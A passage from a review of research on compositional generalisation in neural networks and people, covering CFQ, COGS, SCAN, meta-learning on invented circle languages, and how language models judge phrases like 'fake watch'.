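The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, which makes the presence of a compound in training matter much more than its exact frequency. Suppose that "who produced" makes up 90% of the test compounds and "who directed" the other 10%. If training has the opposite proportions, the compound divergence is only about 0.15, but it rises to 0.87 if "who produced" never occurs in training. With α at 0.5, the two values would be closer, at 0.40 and 0.68.

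A search program then divided the questions so that the atom divergence was at most 0.02 and the compound divergence was as high as possible, about 0.7. Three types of network, two of them Transformers, scored 97–99% when the division was random and 15–19% when the compound divergence was at its maximum. The same procedure on SCAN reduced accuracy from almost 100% to between 1% and 6%. Between these extremes, accuracy fell steadily as the compound divergence rose. The most common mistake on CFQ was to leave something out. For example, the best network ignored "female" in the question "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

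None of these tests requires judgements of plausibility. COGS contains "The giraffe baked a cake" and "A muffin was blessed", and a network has to interpret them like any other sentence. Kim and Linzen also left out cases where English speakers don't extend a pattern. People say "Jane shipped John the cake" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", and COGS doesn't test whether a network can learn that "donate" doesn't allow this pattern. The program that generated CFQ discarded questions that had no possible answer in the database, so the networks never had to recognise implausible questions.

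### More kinds of phrase

The COGS training set has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a plain noun ("a cat") and a noun with a preposition ("a cat on a mat"). Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, suspected that this imbalance was why networks did better on the lexical cases than on the structural ones. They use "type diversity" to mean the number of ways to build a given type of phrase, regardless of the words in it.

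Researchers added new kinds of phrase to the COGS training set and tested small Transformers on sentences like "The cake on the table burned". Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above.

| Added to training | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| more sentences of the original kinds | a cat on a mat | 1.7 |
| "-ing" phrases in subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2 |
| "-ing" phrases in objects | a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8 |
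| adjectives | a big dog | 26.0 |
| relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4 |
| plurals | big dogs | 69.3 |
| verb tenses | will walk | 73.3 |
| two invented kinds of phrase | dogs a1 a bone | 92.4 |

The training set in the first row is the same size as the most varied one, so the improvement didn't come from having more text. Verb tenses are a useful check because they don't add a new kind of noun phrase. As predicted, they made little difference, with a four-point gain that is well within the variation between training runs.

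"-Ing" phrases helped more when they appeared in objects as well as subjects, although the test was about subjects. This is probably because the network had already seen "a cat on a mat" as an object. If both kinds of phrase can appear in objects, and one can also appear in subjects, it is reasonable to guess that the other can too.

Moisio and colleagues found the same pattern in SCAN. They made 120 training sets, nearly all about the same size, and added as many as 90 invented verbs, 90 invented patterns like "opposite", and 16 new ways of ordering three actions. In each category they tested one held-out item, such as "jump". Accuracy started at 0–3% and rose to between 60% and 90% as the training sets included more items of the same type. The curves for words and structures were similar, which is good evidence that structures are not inherently harder than words for Transformers.

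The wrong type of variety could lower accuracy, however. With 90 extra verbs in training, accuracy on "jump" was 93%, but it fell to 76% when the training set also had 90 extra patterns, probably because there were fewer examples of each item. Variety also had a limited effect on SLOG, a harder extension of COGS, where all the changes together raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on subjects with relative clauses stayed below 2%.

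### Imitating answers and earning rewards

The networks discussed so far began with no knowledge of language. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares two ways of further training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two small language models from 2024 that had already trained on large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the correct answer one word or symbol at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model produces eight complete answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely.

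The table shows the percentage of answers that were entirely correct. GeoQuery is a set of geography questions, which the models also had to translate into database queries. The reinforcement-learning figures are for the simplest reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
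| SCAN, turn left | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new patterns | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved results on every test, but usually by only one to four points. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern, brought Llama's score on the SCAN length test to 23.4% but otherwise made little difference.

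The gain seems to come mostly from choosing better among answers that the model could already produce. On the SCAN length test, with one attempt per question, the model solved 11.0% of questions after supervised training and 23.9% after reinforcement learning with the detailed reward. With ten attempts per question, at least one of which had to be right, it solved 23.8% and 24.4% respectively. Fu and Liu also examined the wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery. After supervised training, these contained more of the three-symbol sequences common in the training data. The model has learned a prior that leads it to repeat a familiar fragment where the question calls for a new one.

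Results differ more between tests than between training methods. On COGS and CFQ, both language models scored around 80%, while the networks of 2019 and 2020 had scored between 15% and 35%. There was no such improvement on SCAN. The best recurrent networks of 2018 had reached 90.3% on "turn left", higher than either language model. On length they had reached 20.8%, and the best language model result was less than three points higher. The comparison is rough, because Lake and Baroni picked the best of many designs and showed "turn left" unusually often. A plausible explanation for the difference between tests is that COGS and CFQ use ordinary English, while SCAN's commands and action sequences are less like ordinary text. A large body of English training text already contains many subjects like "the cake on the table", so the combination is no longer held out.

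### What the scores measure

Moisio and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Sun and colleagues found that the ranking of models differed across several tests of compositional generalisation. If the tests all measured the same ability, the rankings should largely agree.

*ReCOGS* (2023) attributes much of the difficulty of COGS to incidental details of the formulas that networks must give as answers. Since phrases such as "on the plate" occur only in objects during training, the relation "on" never comes first in a formula and almost never applies to a variable with a low number. A network can learn this pattern as a rule and then fail on "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase is in the subject, for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Moisio and colleagues report that breaking the pattern by adding filler words such as "um" and moving some phrases to the front of the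 sentence raised accuracy on this case from 0% to 20.5%.

*ReCOGS* also tried adding "-ing" phrases, which had a similar effect. Moisio and colleagues doubted that the numbering was the reason, and tested this. If the numbering were the obstacle, "-ing" phrases in subjects alone should help as much as "-ing" phrases in both subjects and objects. Accuracy was 0.2% with the phrases in subjects alone and 32.0% with them in both, so the numbering explains only a small part of the failure. Format mattered more in some other cases. On questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", a common error was to use the symbol for the unknown person twice. Changing the order of the terms in the formulas, without changing their meaning, reduced the share of answers with this error from 63.2% to 18.1%.

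Giving credit only for perfect answers also hides how close the imperfect ones are. On the SCAN length test, answers from the Llama model with the detailed reward included 98% of the required kinds of action and matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions, but only 23% were entirely correct.

The lexical cases may be too easy, since, as *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out, a network can solve them by putting a new word into a fixed template. The structural cases may be too hard. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues argued in 2025 that "the cake on the table" isn't a well-posed test, because nothing in the training set shows that such a phrase can be a subject. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand long subjects of a form they have never met. But those people have already met many other forms. A learner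 has little reason to treat different kinds of noun phrase as interchangeable if its training set contains only three, and much more reason if it contains eight.

The type-diversity results also conflict with the claim by Keysers and colleagues that compound divergence captures the core difficulty, because accuracy in the new SCAN experiments rose with the divergence. The two findings are compatible, since divergence can rise for different reasons. Keysers and colleagues moved the test questions further from the training questions. Moisio and colleagues kept the same test and added invented words and patterns to the training set, which made it less like the test but gave the network more to generalise from. Readers cannot tell from the divergence alone which change raised it.

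### Vinegar for the peppers

All SCAN commands also make equal sense. An agent can do anything while jumping that it can do while walking, and the command contains everything needed for the answer. In *Compositional Generalization in a Graph-based Model of Distributional Semantics*, Mao, Huebner and Willits (2022) designed an artificial language in which a model has to infer something not stated in the sentence.

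The language's sentences are simple, for example "John preserve cucumber with vinegar". Only some name an instrument. The table shows what a model can learn about three of the foods.

| | grow | spray | preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cucumber** | with fertiliser | never occurs | with vinegar |
| **pepper** | no instrument named | never occurs | no instrument named |
| **berry** | never occurs | with insecticide | with dehydrator |

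After training, the model has to choose the best instrument for "preserve pepper". The verb narrows the choice to vinegar or the dehydrator. The word "pepper" doesn't directly narrow it further, because it never occurs with an instrument. But pepper occurs with the same verbs as cucumber, which suggests that they are the same kind of thing, and cucumber occurs with vinegar and fertiliser. Vinegar is therefore the only instrument that fits both the verb and the kind of food.

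A small Transformer and a simple recurrent network both learned the training sentences perfectly, but on new phrases like "preserve pepper" the Transformer was right only 43% of the time and the recurrent network 6%. A third model, which was not a neural network, scored 100%. It joined the grammatical trees of all the sentences into one large web and measured how closely words were connected in it. Because the researchers supplied the trees, this result, like Smolensky's scheme, shows that a certain structure is enough for the task, but not that a network would learn it from plain text.

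A second study, *Compositional Generalization in Distributional Models of Semantics* (Mao, Huebner and Willits, 2024), compared three kinds of model that learn from plain text.

| Model | Phrases from training (%) | New phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word co-occurrence counts | 25–27 | 23–28 |
| Recurrent network | 84 | 26 |
| Recurrent network, with reversed sentences added | 86 | 57 |
| Small Transformer | 100 | 87 |

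The Transformer's improvement from 43% to 87% is partly due to differences in method. The later version had two layers instead of one, and it only had to rank vinegar first, whereas the 2022 test also required ranking the dehydrator second. But the gap between the Transformer and the recurrent network is large in both studies. *Success and failure of compositional generalisation in distributional models of language* (2025), a journal article on the same kind of artificial language, also found that Transformers and the web of trees succeeded while recurrent networks and co-occurrence counts failed.

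The 2022 study suggests that recurrent networks do badly because they learn to predict the next word, and so tend to group words by what comes after them. Cucumber and pepper follow the same verbs, but only cucumber is followed by an instrument, so the network doesn't group them together. Adding reversed sentences, in which the verbs come after the foods, more than doubled the recurrent network's accuracy. A Transformer can use the words on either side of a food without the reversed sentences.

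This task is closer to common sense than SCAN is, because it depends on what kind of thing a pepper is. "Preserve pepper with dehydrator" is just as grammatical as "preserve pepper with vinegar", and a model can prefer the second only by using what it has learned about vegetables from other sentences. Similarly, someone who has never heard of a sleeping wombat can make sense of the idea by using what they know about other animals.

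The test is still much simpler than the judgements people make. No training sentence pairs peppers with an instrument, so a model could reasonably predict that people don't use one on them. The test doesn't allow for that answer, because it supplies the word "with" and only compares instruments. The categories also have no exceptions. Every vegetable takes vinegar and every fruit takes the dehydrator, although in real kitchens people often dry peppers.

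## People and a network tested on the same invented language

Arguments about how well people handle new combinations have mostly relied on thought experiments. These can mislead, because anyone who imagines learning "photobomb" and immediately understanding "photobomb twice" is also drawing on years of English. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) instead tested people on a small invented language, in a task modelled on SCAN. Lake and Baroni later used the results to compare people with a neural network, and two groups of critics have since given that network much harder tests.

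### Seven made-up words

Each instruction in the language is a string of made-up words, and each answer is a row of coloured circles. The table shows one version of the language.

| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

Four of the words stand for colours, and the other three act on the words around them. "Fep" (roughly "thrice") makes the colour before it appear three times. "Blicket" (roughly "surround") puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it. "Kiki" (roughly "after") swaps whatever is on its left with whatever is on its right. Each participant had a different pairing of words and meanings, and the word order was often unnatural for English, so translating word by word did not help much.

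Participants studied 14 examples, and each rule was shown on its own in only two of them. One colour word, "zup" in this version, appeared alone in the examples but was part of every test instruction, like "jump" in SCAN. The examples stayed on the screen during the test, so participants did not have to remember them. Participants could choose from six colours, including two that had no word, so it was harder to find answers by elimination.

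People were right 88.0% of the time on new instructions with "thrice", 83.3% with "surround" and 86.4% with "after". They got 76.0% right on instructions that combined the rules. The longest examples had five words and four circles, but people got 72.5% right when the instruction had six words and the answer had six circles. Lake and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same 14 examples, using designs that had done well on SCAN. None of the networks got more than 2.5% of the test instructions right.

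The human figures leave out people who failed attention checks, as well as stages where someone had not mastered the examples. Without those exclusions, people's overall accuracy was 72.0%, still far above the networks' accuracy.

### Three assumptions people make

People's mistakes had patterns. In 24.4% of them, the participant gave one circle for each word, as if "fep" were a fifth colour. In 23.3% of the mistakes with "kiki", the participant kept the colours in the order of the words instead of swapping them.

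Lake and colleagues suspected that people had brought these assumptions with them, and tested this with puzzles that had no single right answer. In one, "dax" meant red, and people had to decide what "zup" meant when the only colours available were red and blue. Of 22 people, 18 chose a single blue circle. Psychologists call this assumption, that a new word has a new meaning, mutual exclusivity. Children make it too. If an adult shows a child a ball and a spatula and asks for "the zup", the child usually chooses the spatula, because the ball already has a name.

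In other puzzles, people had to join words without having seen an example of joining, and 93.9% of their answers kept the order of the words. In some puzzles, people had to choose between mutual exclusivity and giving one circle per word, and their answers split evenly.

In a third experiment, 29 people saw no examples and had to guess answers to seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif". Seventeen of them followed all three assumptions: one circle for each word, a different colour for each different word, and colours in the order of the words.

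These assumptions led to mistakes, but they probably also explain much of the success. A person who treated each instruction as a single unit would have no way to answer a new one. Assuming that every word has its own fixed meaning helps a great deal, and in this language it is true. The assumption that every word means one circle is correct for the colour words but not for "fep".

People didn't apply the assumptions rigidly. They relied less on mutual exclusivity when examples contradicted it or when they had six colours to choose from instead of two. Lake and colleagues suggest that with five colours still unnamed, elimination is such a weak clue that people concluded the experimenter wasn't asking them to use it. If so, they were judging what another person intended, which is part of common sense. Knowledge of the world plays no other role here, because any row of circles is as plausible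 as any other.

### Practice with thousands of small languages

The recurrent networks had no training before they were given the invented language, whereas the participants had been learning words all their lives. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a network relevant practice first. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, where "meta-learning" means learning how to learn.

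The network practises on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. Every language has four colour words and three words for rules, but their meanings change between episodes. "Fep" might mean "thrice" in one episode and blue in another. Some of the rules are stranger than any in the human experiment. In one episode, "lug" turns "dax lug wif" into green red green red red, if "dax" is red and "wif" is green.

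In each episode, the network, a small standard Transformer, receives the 14 examples and a new instruction as a single long input. It produces a row of colours, and training adjusts its connections to make the right row more likely. Memorising that "fep" means "thrice" does not help, since that will be false in the next episode. To do well across episodes, the network has to work out what the words mean from the examples in its input. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the connections and tested the network on the language that people had learned.

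The simplest test items need only one rule. "Zup fep" should give yellow yellow yellow, and "zup blicket lug" should give yellow blue yellow. A longer instruction, "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep", needs all three rules. "Kiki" applies last, as the examples make clear, so the instruction has two halves:

- "wif blicket zup" gives green yellow green
- "zup fep" gives yellow yellow yellow

"Kiki" then swaps the halves, and the answer is yellow yellow yellow green yellow green.

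The table compares accuracy on the new instructions. The human figure comes from the 2019 experiment and covers all the instructions together.

| | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Network, best of ten training runs | 100 |
| Network, average of ten training runs | 92.9 |
| Network, best run, with answers sampled | 82.4 |
| People | 80.7 |
| GPT-4 | 58 |
| Same type of network, trained only on the 14 examples | 0 |

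In the first two rows, the network always gives the answer it rates most probable. In the third, a program picks answers at random in proportion to their probability, which imitates the variety in a group of people. The last row suggests that the success came from the practice rather than the Transformer design.

Russin and colleagues report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 58% when the examples in its prompt were sorted by length. The score dates from 2023 and doesn't indicate what current models can do.

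### Shuffled meanings in SCAN and COGS

The same method worked on parts of the older tests. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni made episodes by shuffling the meanings of words, so that "jump" might mean walking in one episode and looking in another. A network trained on these episodes scored 99.78% on held-out "jump" commands, compared with 0.73% for the same type of network trained in the usual way. On the lexical cases in COGS, accuracy rose from 93.92% to 99.13%.

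The shuffling provides evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, which the original SCAN training set lacked. But the researchers decided which words could be exchanged. In COGS, they put 406 common nouns in one group and 103 names in another, so the network didn't have to find these groups from the way words occur in sentences, though a learner might be able to do so.

Shuffling words did not help the network with new structures. It got every item wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni point out that in the circle language the network did handle answers longer than any in the examples, with 77.8% correct when sampled. They suggest that the right kind of practice could also teach longer and more complex structures, but leave this for later work.

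### How new the test languages were

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that the network succeeded only within a very narrow set-up.

Besides the human test language, the original study used 200 languages to check the network's progress. None exactly matched a training language, but Woydt and colleagues found that 179 used a set of three rules that had already occurred together in training, with different words and colours attached. The network could therefore have memorised common sets of rules and used the examples only to find out which word went with which rule. That still takes some learning from the examples, though much less than working out an unfamiliar rule.

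This criticism doesn't apply to the language that people learned. Lake and Baroni excluded from training any language that would match it after a change of words and colours. The three rules never appeared together in training, although, as Goodale and Mascarenhas note, the training covered rules of each kind.

Woydt and colleagues also looked at the languages where the network did worst. It got only 41% correct on the worst one, in which one word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice". The "twice" word appeared in only one example, alongside the "thrice" word, and the answer was six circles of one colour. Other examples showed that the "thrice" word triples a colour, so the "twice" word must double the result. The network often treated both words as "thrice", even though the example would then have nine circles.

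A person might make the same mistake, but could catch it by checking the guess against the example. Woydt and colleagues think this check is the main thing the method lacks. The network answers in one go, without testing a rule against the evidence and correcting it. The researchers see more promise in language models trained to reason at length before answering.

The 41% accuracy was the lowest among 200 languages, and typical accuracy was about 95%. The network tested seems to be a version that Lake and Baroni had deliberately trained to make human-like mistakes about a fifth of the time. That training would explain some wrong answers in every language, but not an accuracy as low as 41%.

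### A hundred new instructions

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version trained only on correct answers, which had been described as perfectly systematic. They kept the human test language and its 14 examples and changed only the instruction the network had to carry out. They generated 100 instructions with the original study's code and ran each with every possible assignment of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

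They looked more closely at the instruction worked through above, "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep". The table shows how often the network gave each kind of answer over 4,320 assignments of words and colours. "Another grouping" means the answer would be right if "blicket" applied last instead of "kiki".

| Answer | Examples in fixed order (%) | Examples shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 46 | 64 |
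| fits another grouping | 24 | 22 |
| fits no grouping | 30 | 14 |

The second column was added because Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the examples might have caused the failure. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy from 70% to 86%, if answers that fit the other grouping also count as right. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider this improvement a problem in itself, because the order of the examples does not affect what the words mean.

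The network's accuracy also depended on which colour was held out of the longer examples, though it shouldn't have. The network was right 62% of the time when that colour was green, but only 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

Goodale and Mascarenhas describe this instruction as a very minor variation of one in the original test, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which the network got right. But the variation makes the task harder. The original instruction has only one colour, so the answer is six yellow circles whether or not the network swaps the halves, and whichever rule it applies last. Getting it right was therefore weak evidence that the network had learned "kiki", and the new instruction is a better test.

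The 25 instructions with a score of zero are harder to interpret. If the network's errors were random, it should sometimes have been right by luck. A score of zero over so many assignments might mean that it consistently grouped the words in a way the designers hadn't intended. Woydt and colleagues found some behaviour like this in another language, where the network mostly kept to one unintended grouping but gave erratic answers to a few instructions of the same form. A consistent misreading would be a milder failure than random error, but it would still be a failure here if the examples showed which rule applies last.

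### One, four and nine repetitions

In every practice language, a rule produced two to eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions to see what happened outside that range.

The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, perhaps because it had never produced such a long answer. But it also failed when the number was one and the rule left the colour unchanged. Outside the range, it failed even when the instruction was identical to one of the examples and it only had to copy the answer from the input. Accuracy also fell towards the upper end of the range, where rules had been rarer during practice.

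They then trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One network, trained on rules that produced two to eight circles, but never four, could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. Another was trained on every length equally often and struggled to generalise at all.

The missing four is stronger evidence than the missing nine because four lies within the range of the training data, with familiar cases on both sides. Nine lies outside that range, where other kinds of network also do badly. A learner with any general idea of repeating something a given number of times should be able to handle four, but the network seems to have learned each number separately.

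### New instructions in a familiar kind of task

Russin and colleagues explain how the network can succeed with new combinations and still fail in these ways. The instruction "zup blicket lug" is out-of-distribution for anyone who learns from the 14 examples alone, because none of them combines "zup" with another word. But the episode as a whole is in-distribution for the trained network, which has practised 100,000 times the task of studying a few examples of a circle language and then using a word that appeared only on its own.

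Lake and Baroni accept this. They write that the method does not handle kinds of generalisation that the network hasn't practised, and that practice alone will not prepare a standard network for episodes unlike those in training. They don't appear to have published a direct reply to either critique. Irie and Lake (2024) defend the general approach in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They think networks have often failed at such tasks because ordinary training neither rewards the skill nor gives any chance to practise it. They also concede that a network that has practised one kind of problem will probably not carry the skill over to a very different kind, and that designing the practice usually takes human ingenuity.

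Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) ask in *Is human compositionality meta-learned?* whether people, too, can handle new combinations only in areas for which evolution or earlier experience has prepared them. If so, the network's dependence on practice would make it more like a person. They find some support for this idea in child development. Older children learn new tasks more efficiently than younger ones, and children get better at combining rules as they grow. According to Irie and Lake, pre-school children seem able to work out the combined effect of two visual changes, but infants do not.

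This evidence fits the idea that people acquire the skill by practice and the idea that it matures with the brain equally well. *Is human compositionality meta-learned?* also acknowledges that some inborn structure may be necessary, and that the practice episodes used so far are unlike anything a child experiences. Irie and Lake know of no successful network trained on the kind and amount of experience that children get.

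The complaint about artificial practice applies less to language models. Ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new phrases, so a model that learns to predict text gets some of this practice without anyone designing it. Russin and colleagues report that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on held-out SCAN combinations with a plain prompt, but 99.7% with a prompt that led it from easier steps to harder ones. However, these models learn from trillions of words, while Irie and Lake estimate that a child needs millions.

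Lack of practice is a good explanation for the network's failure at nine repetitions, because the human participants could already count, while the network had seen only circle languages and had no other source of knowledge about numbers. It explains the failure at four less well, because the network had practised on the numbers either side. The network was very small, with about 1.4 million adjustable connections, and a larger one might learn a more general skill from wider practice, though neither critique tested this.

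### People as the standard

People were wrong on about a fifth of the instructions, so a network that is sometimes wrong might still be as systematic as people are. Lake and Baroni set out to match people's performance, including their mistakes. During training, they gave the network the correct answer 80% of the time and otherwise gave it a mistake of the kind people make, such as one circle for each word or a rule with its two sides swapped.

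The network's sampled score (82.4%) is therefore close to the human score (80.7%) partly because of how it was trained. The mix of mistakes matched less well. Answering with one circle per word accounted for 56.3% of the network's errors and 24.4% of people's. However, the network and people tended to make more errors on the same instructions.

Lake and Baroni also measured how well different models predicted each answer people gave. In the table, a score closer to zero means a better prediction. The first column covers the test with 14 examples, and the second covers the experiment in which people guessed without examples.

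| Model | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules, with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| Correct rules, with human-like biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| Network trained on correct answers only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Network trained on human-like answers | −358.1 | −693.1 |

In the first column, the network and a symbolic program with the same biases are practically tied. The researchers gave the program an advantage by supplying the correct rules, which the network had to find. Even so, these results can't show whether people are more like the network or the program. The network is well ahead in the second column, but there it had trained on other participants' answers, while the program had only the three fixed assumptions.

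Goodale and Mascarenhas reject human performance as the standard for judging systematicity, because people's slips can hide a systematic ability. A person who once had an unpleasant experience with someone called Bill might stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", but nobody would conclude that the person couldn't understand such sentences. It is harder to defend the network by separating its underlying ability from its mistakes, because the version that failed on the new instructions was trained only on correct answers and was meant to have no human-like slips. They add that matching people's answers, however closely, would still leave systematicity unexplained.

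Human performance is still a reasonable standard for the narrower question of whether a network can do what people do in this task. But people and the network have only been compared on the original ten instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that they did not give their new instructions to people. They strongly suspect that people would do better than the network, and argue that those who claim the two match should have to test it.

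People would probably make mistakes on the longer instructions, since more than a quarter of their answers to the longest original ones were wrong. It would be surprising if their accuracy depended on whether the held-out colour was yellow or green, or if they could learn to repeat a colour three times and five times but not four. An experiment to test this would be fairly easy to run, since participants in the original one took 23 minutes on average.

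## How people and language models interpret new phrases

Participants could work out the meaning of each word in the circle language only from the examples. By contrast, someone who hears the ordinary phrase "pet bird" already knows a lot about pets and birds, and has to decide how much of it applies to pet birds. Psychologists call this process conceptual combination.

### Sports that are also games

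A brown cow is anything that is both brown and a cow. By the same simple rule, a sport that is also a game is anything that belongs to both categories. In *Compositionality and Concepts*, the psychologist Hampton (2017) reviews three decades of experiments in which people broke this rule.

In an experiment published in 1988, 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, they judged which of the activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They accepted 25% of the games they had said were not sports, and 54% of the sports they had said were not games. People changing their minds in the meantime probably does not fully explain this, because they should then also have rejected many of the activities they had placed in both categories, and they rejected only 11% of those.

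Martin Jönsson found a similar pattern with videos. In one, a man was clearly smoking but a poor example of someone walking. Everyone agreed he was smoking, and 39% agreed he was walking, yet 70% agreed he was "smoking and walking". People treat "or" just as loosely. In another of Hampton's experiments, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and half called it a vegetable, but 90% said it was either a fruit or a vegetable.

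Hampton's explanation is that people judge whether something belongs to a category by how many of the category's typical features it has. Suppose a sport's typical features are exercise, training and special clothing, a game's are competition, fun and rules, and something needs two of the three to belong to either category. Rock climbing has all three features of a sport but only one feature of a game, fun, so it is a sport but not a game. But if people pool the six features and require four, rock climbing qualifies as a sport that is also a game, because its strong match with one category makes up for its weak match with the other.

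This theory predicts that people will more often judge a face with a borderline expression to be a "happy adult" if it looks more typically adult, even if it looks no happier. Hampton found this effect with cartoon faces that each clearly belonged to a child or an adult.

### What a pet bird gains and loses

Pooling features is only the first step, because some of them conflict. When Hampton asked people to describe pets, birds and "pets which are birds", the combination lost some features of each category. Pets are cuddly and birds fly south in winter, but neither is true of pet birds. The combination also gained features that people did not give for pets or birds in general, such as living in a cage and talking.

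People could have learned these facts from real parrots, so Hampton also asked participants to imagine things that don't exist. For "a fruit that is also a kind of furniture", one participant described a couch made from a banana modified to grow very large and ripen very slowly. For "a bird that is also a kitchen utensil", another described a woodpecker trained to whisk eggs, which would be useful on camping trips because it needs no electricity, but unhygienic. These answers are good examples of common-sense compositionality. The first participant, for instance, had to notice that bananas are too small to sit on and soon rot, and then solve both problems.

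The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that concepts cannot be prototypes, which are sets of typical features like those in Hampton's theory, because concepts must combine by rule and prototypes don't. A typical pet is a cat or a dog and a typical fish is a cod or a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, so the prototype of the whole doesn't follow from the prototypes of the parts. Hampton accepts the observation about pet fish but concludes instead that meanings don't always combine by rule alone.

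The sports experiment makes it hard to reconcile the two views by saying that a rule settles what counts as a pet fish, while knowledge of the world only tells us what pet fish are usually like. Hampton asked people what belonged in the category, not what was typical of it. Their answers were still far from arbitrary. Across several pairs of categories, ratings for the two individual categories accounted for an average of 93% of the variation in ratings for the combination.

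### Is a fake watch a watch?

When people combine concepts in this way, there is often no single correct answer, so *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) compares language models with the full range of people's answers. It uses questions such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?" Most people think that a fake watch is a watch but a counterfeit dollar is not a dollar. A fake crowd might be a crowd if it consists of paid actors, but less so if it consists of painted dummies.

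Ross and colleagues had human ratings for 798 adjective-noun pairs, made from 12 adjectives and 102 nouns. About 12 people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Of these pairs, 180 never occur in C4, a large collection of web text. They treated these 180 as new to the models, whose training data were not public.

In the first test, a short story gave the information needed to answer the question, for instance by explaining what a fake crowd was made of. The best models were open ones from 2023 and 2024, and they answered about as well as people did. Almost all the models did as well on new pairs as on common ones, though the test had only 28 pairs, six of them new.

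In the main test, the models had no story to rely on. The researchers took the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers and compared these probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer. If P is the people's share for an answer, Q is the model's probability for it and M is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the five answers. The result is 0 if the two sets of figures are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If a model puts all its probability on one answer, the divergence is 0.31 when half of the people chose that answer and 0.19 when two-thirds did.

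The best model, Llama 3 70B, had an average divergence of 0.17 from people's answers and was equally close to people on new pairs. Ross and colleagues counted a divergence of up to 0.25 as reasonably human-like, and the model met this standard on 75.3% of pairs. The standard is fairly lenient, because a model can meet it by giving only the most popular answer whenever two-thirds of people give that answer.

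The table shows the average divergence for two groups of adjectives. With the first group, the thing described is often not an example of the noun, while with the second it usually is.

| | "Fake", "counterfeit" and similar | "Useful", "homemade" and similar | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
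| Equal probability for every answer | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Llama 3 70B did well overall because it did very well on the second group, where nearly everyone usually says "definitely yes". With adjectives like "fake", its answers were further from people's than those of a program that treats all five answers as equally likely. It chose "definitely yes" too often and almost never chose "unsure".

The models also had trouble with exceptions in the second group. People's answers to "Is a homemade cat still a cat?" were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", but nearly all the models strongly favoured "definitely yes". Homemade bread is bread and homemade soup is soup, so the models' preference looks like a learned prior. When the researchers had Llama 3 70B write 12 stories about a homemade cat before answering, it wrote about knitted and cardboard cats, and its divergence from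 people fell from 1.00 to 0.33. The model evidently had the knowledge but didn't use it when answering directly. However, writing stories didn't help in general, and it reduced the share of pairs on which the model matched people to 61.4%.

Most of the models also answered "definitely yes" when asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence. People tended to say "probably yes".

### Whether analogy is enough

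A good answer about a new adjective-noun pair doesn't show how a person or model reached it. Someone who has never thought about counterfeit scarves might reason that a scarf is an accessory like a watch, and that a counterfeit watch is still a watch, so a counterfeit scarf is probably still a scarf. They would reach this answer without working out how "counterfeit" changes the meaning of "scarf". In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) tested whether this kind of analogy could explain their earlier results.

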